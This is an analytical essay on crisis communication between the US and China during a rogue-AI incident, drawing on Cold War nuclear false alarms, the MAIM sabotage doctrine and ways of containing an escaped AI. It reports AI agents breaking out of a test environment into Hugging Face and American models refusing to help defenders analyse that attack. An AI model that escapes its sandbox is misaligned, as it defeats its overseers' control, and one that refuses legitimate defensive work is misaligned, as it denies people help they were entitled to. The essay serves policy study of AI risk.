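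Measures with worldwide reach are far more dangerous. Michael Vermeer of RAND did a preliminary study of three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice: a global internet shutdown, a specialised AI to counter the rogue one, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a Vox article on the study, calls the specialised system a "hunter-killer". If it entered Chinese computers uninvited, Chinese engineers would see a second intrusion. The pulse would come from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth and damage electronics over a large area. Russian radar crews feared such an explosion when they saw the Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

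A government that admits losing control also reveals that its country has built a powerful system and cannot manage it. Brown wanted little publicity for the false alarms of June 1980, partly for a similar reason. A rival that has found the system in its own computers already knows some of this, and the government could limit its notice to where the system is and how to stop it. But even a short notice would be risky if it might persuade the rival to attack the laboratory that built the system.

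### A halt that the rival has to believe

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of thinking. The project stops training its most advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and its board sees no safe way to resume for some time. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Washington tell China about the halt, ideally with verifiable evidence of the dangerous capabilities, and begin working towards a non-proliferation treaty.

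The message would be harder to believe if it came during a crisis over Taiwan and a copy of the model had already entered Chinese telephone networks. Chinese officials could read it in three ways. It could be true, and the intrusion an accident. The halt could be a cover story, with training continuing at a secret site while Washington urged China to stop. Or the intrusion could be a deliberate attack, with the halt as an excuse. Several kinds of evidence would help them decide:

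| Evidence | If it was an accident | If the halt is a cover story | If it was an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks the system entered | Probably scattered, with some in the United States | Much the same as in an accident | Probably concentrated in Chinese military, power and communications networks |
| Electricity use at American data centres | Falls at all the project's sites | Falls at the known site, continues at a secret one | Little use as evidence |
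| American help in removing the system | A full list of affected machines | Possibly also a full list | A partial list, or delays |
| Access for inspectors | Broad, with some limits to protect secrets | Only to the known site | Probably refused |

Evidence that rules out an attack may not rule out a cover story for secret training. An attacker would lose a lot by handing over a full list of affected machines, but a project that was secretly still training could supply one and lose little. To rule out the cover story, China would need evidence about the data centres themselves.

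That evidence is difficult to obtain. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computing. A complete halt would be easier to verify, because an idle data centre uses little electricity. But the project would probably want to keep some machines running for safety research, and inspecting the known sites cannot rule out a secret one. Monitoring devices built into the chips could help, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND estimate that these may take several years to develop, and a more hopeful estimate of about 18 months for a prototype. Either timeline would be too slow to help much in a crisis that had already begun.

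A demonstration that convinced Chinese engineers the model was dangerous might also show them what they could build. The American project could let a few of them watch tests on an isolated computer without explaining how it had trained the model, but the engineers might then suspect it of staging the results.

### Sabotaging a dangerous project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to disrupt such a project before it succeeds, through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or physical attacks on data centres. The threat is meant to deter governments from starting these projects.

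Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a government sabotages a rival's AI project before it succeeds. The threat can work even if the victim would never learn who carried out the sabotage. One example they give of what should provoke a response is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation with no human involvement. They also recommend inspections, talks about where the limits lie, and a ladder of increasingly severe steps, so that a government can show alarm without going straight to its most destructive option.

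An accident could invite an attack under this doctrine, because loss of control is one of the dangers that sabotage is supposed to prevent. A government that reported losing control would be telling its rival that the danger had arrived. If we ignore every other cost, it reduces its risk of attack by disclosing only if

q < p × r

where q is the chance that the rival attacks after being told, p is the chance that it discovers a hidden incident, and r is the chance that it attacks after such a discovery. With invented values of 10% for q, 50% for p and 40% for r, disclosing carries a 10% risk of attack and hiding carries 20%. If a policy of sabotage added 25 percentage points to both q and r, the risks would be 35% and 32.5%, and hiding would become slightly safer. Governments that adopt MAIM could prevent this by promising not to attack a project that reports its own accident, stops work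 and admits inspectors, although a frightened rival might break the promise.

An attack might also do nothing to contain the accident, so sabotage makes more sense before a system escapes than after. Bombing the original data centre would not remove copies running elsewhere, and it might kill the engineers or destroy the records needed to find those copies.

Other critics think governments would choose the wrong moment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the United States and China cannot observe each other's AI development well enough, so one might sabotage ordinary work or miss a real advance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. That would leave governments with only the threat of missile strikes, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

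Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. Governments would indeed fear each other's projects in any case. But under a declared policy of sabotage, a government that suffers an accident also knows that its rival has prepared an attack for such an occasion. The ladder also works only if there is time between the steps, and a sudden escape might leave none.

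Wildeford doubts the whole theory in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Wildeford and a co-author, Oscar Delaney, question whether either country could gain a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI systems designing their own successors could turn a small lead into a very large one.

Two RAND proposals would rely less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the country's AI industry and other systems resilient enough to withstand a rival's advances. They draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The Soviet Union could wait for nuclear explosions on its own soil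 before retaliating, partly because it expected enough of its missiles to survive. A country whose power grid could withstand a rogue AI would likewise have less reason to bomb a foreign laboratory. But this protection takes years to build and might fail against a system that kept improving.

### How speed changes the value of a channel

Experts disagree about how quickly such a crisis might develop. David Abecassis, one of MAIM's critics, argues that AI systems designing their successors could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the timescale at months to years. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions the possibility that an AI could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, and calls this speculative but not thoroughly refuted.

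A channel helps only if the whole exchange can be completed in the time available, and the line is rarely the slowest part. In the late 1950s, the United States created the CRITIC system to send urgent intelligence to the White House, and within a year it had cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one. Suppose a warning about an AI system takes an hour to reach the president, who takes three hours to approve a message. The message takes 17 minutes to arrive, as Kosygin's did in 1967, and the other side takes 12 hours to answer, as the Chinese foreign ministry did in 2001. The exchange would take more than 16 hours, and an instantaneous line would save only 17 minutes.

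If the number of copies of the system doubled every six hours, it would grow more than sixfold during that 16-hour exchange and 256-fold during the 48 hours' notice that the US–China defence line requires. If it doubled every hour, it would grow more than 65,000-fold during the exchange alone. Growth would slow as the system ran out of suitable computers, but governments could not count on that happening in time.

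| Time before the harm becomes hard to reverse | What the two governments could do |
|---|---|
| Weeks | Exchange records, send experts and negotiate access to each other's data centres |
| Days | Consult their leaders and agree on which networks to disconnect |
| Hours | Exchange a notice and a query between duty officers, and take steps that leaders have already approved |
| Minutes | Carry out measures arranged beforehand |

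Consultation is possible if the crisis lasts for days, and a good channel could then make a large difference. If it lasts for minutes, the channel is mainly useful beforehand, for agreeing on who may act and how. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a domestic version of such an agreement for the American project. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run stopped at once by asking one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, so that it could not talk them out of the decision. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior officials.

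Rivals could agree on similar steps. For example, each could disconnect certain data centres on its own territory as soon as either sent an agreed signal. False alarms would be inevitable, so these steps should be easy to reverse, like starting the bombers' engines in June 1980.

In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Domestic plans like this make it more likely that someone will be ready to act, but they could conflict if the two governments never compare them. One government might cut an international link that the other was relying on to trace the system.

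### Is the nuclear comparison worth making?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works acknowledge that AI differs greatly from nuclear technology. AI is software, it advances faster, private companies lead its development, and outsiders find it harder to monitor. Governments also lack a shared view of its dangers like the one that formed after the bombing of Hiroshima.

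Hatz still finds the comparison useful, because researchers can learn from nuclear history without copying its institutions. The comparison gives them concepts such as deterrence and stability, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. They can also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Governments that want agreements on AI can expect rivals to object for the same reason.

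Hatz's review cannot show how many scholars reject the comparison altogether. It included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI and that examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. Researchers who thought the comparison useless would seldom have written such a paper.

*Today's AI Threat*, an essay summary from the Stanford security centre CISAC, calls the comparison with nuclear war misleadingly simple. The essay argues that all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the most dangerous parts of the nuclear arms race, and that people who equate AI with a sudden nuclear attack could repeat the mistake. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of damage to climate and society that might follow a nuclear war. Nuclear winter is a much better match than a missile alarm for a system that spreads for weeks through power grids, markets and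 communications. But the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 are still the closer comparison for a rival leader deciding whether to strike on an ambiguous warning, because nuclear winter involves no such decision.

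## Which responses to an AI incident signal danger

When an AI incident reaches a rival, each government judges it partly by what the other does next. Outsiders can observe some of these responses too. The table lists eight responses that made Cold War accidents more dangerous, or could have, and describes the situation in early December 2026.

| Danger sign | Historical case | What an outsider could measure | Reading, December 2026 | Innocent explanation |
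|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising an alert or retaliating before an independent check | In June 1980 SAC told bomber crews to start their engines a minute before NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything | Time from the first military move to the first check against a separate source | Present in the one known case: aircraft took off before officials re-examined the report on the Chinese ship | The move protects forces and is easy to reverse |
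| A long gap between detection and notice | Moscow admitted the Chernobyl accident nearly 68 hours after the explosion | Days from the first internal record to the notice | Between one day and four weeks at American AI companies; no known case between rival governments | Staff are still working out what happened |
| Silence on the channel, or suspending it as punishment | China's foreign ministry took twelve hours to answer the American ambassador in 2001, and China cancelled military talks in 2022 | Hours until someone acknowledges a message; share of planned meetings that take place | No reading possible, because neither government has said that the channel is open | Officials are waiting for instructions |
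| Using a rival's admitted accident for advantage | The Soviet news agency publicised NORAD's 1979 false alarm weeks before a NATO decision on new missiles | Demands, sanctions or military moves that follow the admission | Mild: Chinese state media used OpenAI's break-in to promote a Chinese model | The criticism is fair |
| Dismissing a rival's halt as a trick | In 1985 Washington called a Soviet halt to nuclear tests propaganda | Whether the government names evidence that would convince it | Untested, because no government has announced a halt to AI development | Nobody can verify the halt |
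| Keeping a suspect system running for fear of falling behind | The United States kept armed bombers in the air after a crash in 1966 | Length of the pause after an incident, and whether it shrinks when a competitor releases a model | Mixed: OpenAI restarted its tests in early July, then paused some of them later that month | Engineers need to run the system to find the fault |
| Punishing the person who reports | Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his logbook in 1983 | Dismissals among people who reported problems, compared with similar colleagues | Disputed: OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | The person broke an unrelated rule |
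| Removing human checks after a near miss | No clear case; the United States added a check after June 1980 | Approvals required before and after; time spent on each item | No known removal, but some signs of weaker checking | A better check has replaced the old one |

### Alerts, delays and silence

A military move made before any check is more worrying if nobody can reverse it. The bomber crews of June 1980 shut down their engines again, but sailors could not have undone a boarding of the Chinese ship. Outsiders can often track ships and aircraft, but they seldom learn when somebody checked the intelligence. In the ship case, that timing became known only through a leak months later. Even then, CNN could not establish whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*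 (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

Delays are easier to date, but notice can be late because someone concealed the incident or because they did not know about it. *中国AI成功救场后，OpenAI才发觉自家模型闯祸了* (2026), on the Chinese news site Guancha, relays a Reuters report on the Hugging Face break-in. The agents involved tried to break out of their test environment around 9 July, nine or ten days before OpenAI's staff found the traces in internal logs. Four people familiar with the company's work told Reuters that it ran many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. OpenAI said the report contained inaccuracies but did not name any when asked. If the four are right, the company was probably not hiding anything during those days, but it also could not warn anyone about an incident it had not yet found in its logs.

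The acceptable delay depends on how soon the victim has to act. Three days may be tolerable for a company repairing its servers, but it would be far too long for a government deciding within hours whether to retaliate.

Outsiders can learn little from silence on a line until they know how quickly replies normally come. The United States has published yearly counts of the notices it exchanged with Russia without revealing their contents. The American and Chinese governments could do the same for test messages on the AI channel, and could also publish the typical time to acknowledgment. They were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, so there is no normal pattern yet to compare a missed reply with.

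Suspending talks is a more visible response, and Beijing had an occasion to do it on 8 September, when the FBI and two other American agencies accused four Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of others to copy their abilities. The agencies said this was happening on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's foreign ministry told Washington to refrain from smears but called for more cooperation in the same reply, as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The two governments agreed on the incident channel less than three weeks later. This is a good sign but only a modest one, because the leaders already had a summit planned and Beijing would have lost a lot by cancelling talks that month.

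### Gains from a rival's accident

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Chinese state media were using the case to promote Chinese models. American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. Xinhua's *美AI测试失控 中国模型如何“救场”* (2026) presented this as a rescue and as proof of Chinese models' distinctive advantages. On the same day, *Chinese oepn-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) cited experts who said that blocking access to technology could not deal with global AI risks, an argument that also suits China's campaign against American chip controls.

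Both articles are mild examples, because Hugging Face had itself described the refusals and neither article asked OpenAI or Washington for anything. A demand attached to an offer of help would be more serious, as would new sanctions within days of an admission. The most dangerous response would be a military move while the other country's networks were down. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, gained little goodwill in Washington from the episode, since it was one of the four companies that the American agencies accused in September.

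The ship case gave Beijing stronger grounds for complaint, because American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel on false evidence. Yet Feng used it to argue for cooperation on AI safety. Shen Yi of Fudan University told the newspaper that the two countries could keep technical failures from turning into security crises without sharing their core algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Feng's article appeared four days before Trump and Xi appeared together in Washington, which may partly explain its restraint.

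### Doubts about a halt

The closest historical example of a halt that a rival doubted comes from nuclear testing. In August 1985 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests, called the offer propaganda and carried on testing. Gorbachev maintained the halt until February 1987. In the summer of 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, sent seismologists to Kazakhstan to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. These instruments could have detected much smaller explosions than distant stations could.

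Washington could believe that the Soviet tests had stopped and still have reasons to continue its own, so refusing to join a halt is weak evidence of danger. A government gives stronger evidence of danger if it refuses without saying what evidence would change its mind, because its rival then gains nothing by opening its sites.

In September 2026, Bessent ruled out an American pause because "the Chinese won't pause". China had not offered one, so he was predicting its behavior rather than rejecting an offer. If China did announce a pause, outsiders could see whether Washington asked for electricity records and inspections or turned the offer down the same day.

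### Suspect systems and weaker checks

In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium. The Air Force still kept armed bombers in the air, although fewer of them, because it feared a Soviet surprise attack would destroy those on the ground. The flights ended only after another bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland two years later.

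The second bomber had been circling Thule to keep watch on the early-warning radar there. Scott Sagan has pointed out that if the bomber had crashed into the radar, American commanders would have lost contact with the plane and the radar at the same time, as they would in an attack. The United States flew these patrols because it feared the Soviet Union, and one of them could have produced a convincing false alarm.

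OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to classify. It restarted its tests within days of the early July compromise of its own research systems, but paused parts of its testing infrastructure after the Hugging Face break-in, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). Neither decision shows whether the company feared falling behind.

According to Guancha, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, asked how much any leading company would really invest in tedious safety measures while racing to release the best and fastest models. Once there are enough incidents, researchers could test this by comparing how long companies pause when a competitor has just released a model with how long they pause at other times.

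Engineers can also have a good reason to keep a suspect system running. NORAD did so in June 1980 to recreate a fault, but the test set off a second alert. Anyone who reproduces an AI failure for study should therefore disconnect the system from real networks first.

Human checks can weaken without anyone removing them. The American military used AI to choose thousands of targets and missed a note saying that one of them was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI work, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. A shortage of trained staff is a fairly innocent explanation for a missed note, but it is also a reason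 to approve fewer targets.

Suppose a team has 100 working hours a week to check targets. It can spend two hours on each of 50 targets, but only six minutes on each if AI raises the number to 1,000. The rules still require a person to approve every target.

The share of AI outputs that reviewers correct is hard to interpret, because it falls both when the AI improves and when the reviewers stop checking. A military could tell which is happening by planting known errors in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could publish the result without naming any targets. The test would also show whether military staff are prone to the "cognitive surrender" that Defense One reported among ordinary users of language models.

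### Reassuring signs

Other responses suggest that two rivals are managing an incident well. These can mislead too, so the last column gives a reason for doubt.

| Reassuring sign | Historical case | What an outsider could measure | Reading, December 2026 | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine exchanges | Washington and Moscow exchanged 2,073 notices under New START in 2022, despite the war in Ukraine | Messages or meetings a year, and how many go ahead during a quarrel | Moderate: regular meetings of experts, and an official dialogue that has only just begun | Staff may exchange forms that nobody reads |
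| Joint exercises | American and Russian officers watched for false alarms together as the year 2000 began | Exercises that include the officials who would handle a real incident | None publicly known for AI incidents | Both sides may rehearse only easy cases |
| Published reviews | Two senators reported on NORAD's false alarms in 1980 | Time to publication; whether outsiders saw the logs | Present for the Hugging Face break-in; three senators have asked for a review of the ship case | The organisation may leave out its worst findings |
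| Restraint in the face of a rival's alert | In November 1983 Perroots advised against raising American readiness | Whether forces stay at normal readiness after the rival raises its own | Untested in an AI incident, as far as is publicly known | Officials may not have noticed the alert |

Chinese and American experts have had more practice talking to each other than their governments have. Tsinghua University's security centre and the Brookings Institution held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security after October 2019, about one every six months, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The participants also wrote three reports on terminology, which will be useful if officials ever need to describe a software failure to each other quickly. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director,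 warns in the same collection that governments may come to interpret system failures as hostile intent.

These meetings are evidence of goodwill among specialists, but specialists cannot send an official warning in an emergency. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the US and Chinese governments themselves need a habit of talking to each other. The best measure of that habit would be the number of official exchanges that continue through their next serious dispute.

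A joint exercise would be informative if it included failures. The organisers could give one team a false first report, as Chernobyl's managers gave Moscow, and see how long the team took to correct the message it had already sent. They could also leave one team's query unanswered for six hours and watch what the other team did with its forces. If both governments sent only diplomats who read out prepared statements, the exercise would show little beyond their willingness to talk.

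Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government's restraint reflects caution or ignorance. Perroots held back in 1983 without knowing the full extent of the Soviet alert, so his decision is weaker evidence of American caution than it would be if he had known. An outsider would want evidence that the government had seen the rival's alert and discussed it before deciding not to raise the readiness of its own forces.

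### Risk of war and risk of an uncontrolled AI

Some of these signs raise the risk of war without making any AI system harder to control. The chatbot in the ship case had stopped after producing its answer, and boarding the ship would have been just as dangerous if a tired analyst had invented the cargo. Exploiting a rival's accident also mostly raises the risk of war, though it gives the rival a reason to hide the next one too.

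Keeping a suspect system running, cutting human checks and punishing people who report problems all make it more likely that a misaligned system will continue to act. This would be true even if the countries involved were allies.

A late notice increases both risks, because it gives the system longer to spread and the victim longer to conclude that it is under attack. Silence on the channel also increases both risks if the governments need each other's help to find every copy. Dismissing a rival's genuine halt could lead a government to hurry its own project and plan to sabotage the rival's.

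Rivalry adds to the danger of an uncontrolled AI only if it changes how people build and use AI. Kempkey and colleagues speculate that in smaller wars, leaders might put poorly tested systems into service if they lacked time, and might give those systems more information and let them act without approval if they lacked staff. They concede that ordinary competition between developers might produce the same haste. To blame a rivalry, an outsider would therefore need to see a change that followed a rise in tension, such as shorter testing before release or new permission for a system to act without a human decision.

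Fear of a rival has sometimes made governments more careful. In November 1983, with relations at their worst in years, the Politburo decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed across the border. In November 2024, although China and the United States trusted each other no more than before, Xi and Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, writing in Xiao and colleagues' collection, calls this a clear red line.

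Commanders also have selfish reasons for caution, since an unpredictable weapon can lose a battle or kill its own side. Kempkey and colleagues accept that a war could make commanders prefer slower deployment of systems they know to be reliable. Whether a government chooses haste or caution probably depends on how much the safeguards reduce speed. If a safer system is nearly as fast, a frightened government has little reason to choose a less safe one.

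### What the lists can miss

There are few cases to learn from, and a lack of retaliation so far is as weak a sign of safety here as it was for missile alarms. Even if each AI break-in had a 26% chance of provoking retaliation, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that ten in a row provoked none. The break-ins of 2026 are even weaker evidence, because none is known to have involved a rival government.

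Secrecy also makes the danger signs less reliable. A case more serious than that of the Chinese ship might never become public. Nearly all the signs in the first table come from the United States because American companies, senators and reporters have published far more than their Chinese counterparts, not because the United States is the more dangerous country. A government that hid every incident would show hardly any signs, so a clean record in a secretive country is weak evidence of safety. Messages that the rival can confirm receiving are better evidence.

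Anyone who watches for eight warning signs will usually find at least one, even after a harmless incident. If each sign has a 20% chance of appearing after a harmless incident, independently of the others, at least one will appear after 83% of such incidents and at least two after 50%. A particular pair named beforehand would appear after only 4%. The KGB officers who worked on RYAN had a list of warning signs but no comparable list of observations that would count against an attack. An analyst of AI incidents should write both lists before an incident and set a date for checking how often each sign appeared when nothing was wrong.

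### Which combinations matter most

Several signs of danger can have the same cause, so they are not independent. A slow bureaucracy produces both late notices and unanswered calls, so seeing both is little more evidence of danger than seeing one. Two signs together are stronger evidence when one rules out the innocent explanation for the other.

The clearest danger signal is a raised military alert combined with silence on the communication channel between the two powers. Leaders who can order aircraft into the air within minutes cannot easily blame slow procedures for their failure to answer a call. The same alert is much less alarming when it comes with an explanation, such as the one Washington sent Moscow on 11 September 2001.

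A long delay would also be a strong sign of danger if the person who wanted to give notice sooner was then punished, because confusion would no longer explain the delay. The public record does not establish that this happened at OpenAI. The company took four weeks to notify Australia and later dismissed three safety researchers, but the published accounts do not link the dismissals to the delay. OpenAI also let outside investigators examine its agents' behaviour.

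The risk of an uncontrolled AI would be greatest if a government kept a suspect system running, reduced the number of people who could stop it, and refused to look at evidence that its rival had halted its own. A government could plausibly excuse each step, but all three together would mean that officials feared the rival more than the system and had given up the means of checking whether they were right to. No government is publicly known to have done all three.

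The most pressing danger at the end of 2026 is a fast military response with no equally fast way to explain it. When American aircraft took off to intercept the Chinese ship that spring, a call on the defence line to Beijing required 48 hours' notice. The boarding would have been over long before the two sides could talk on that line, and neither government has yet announced a faster line.
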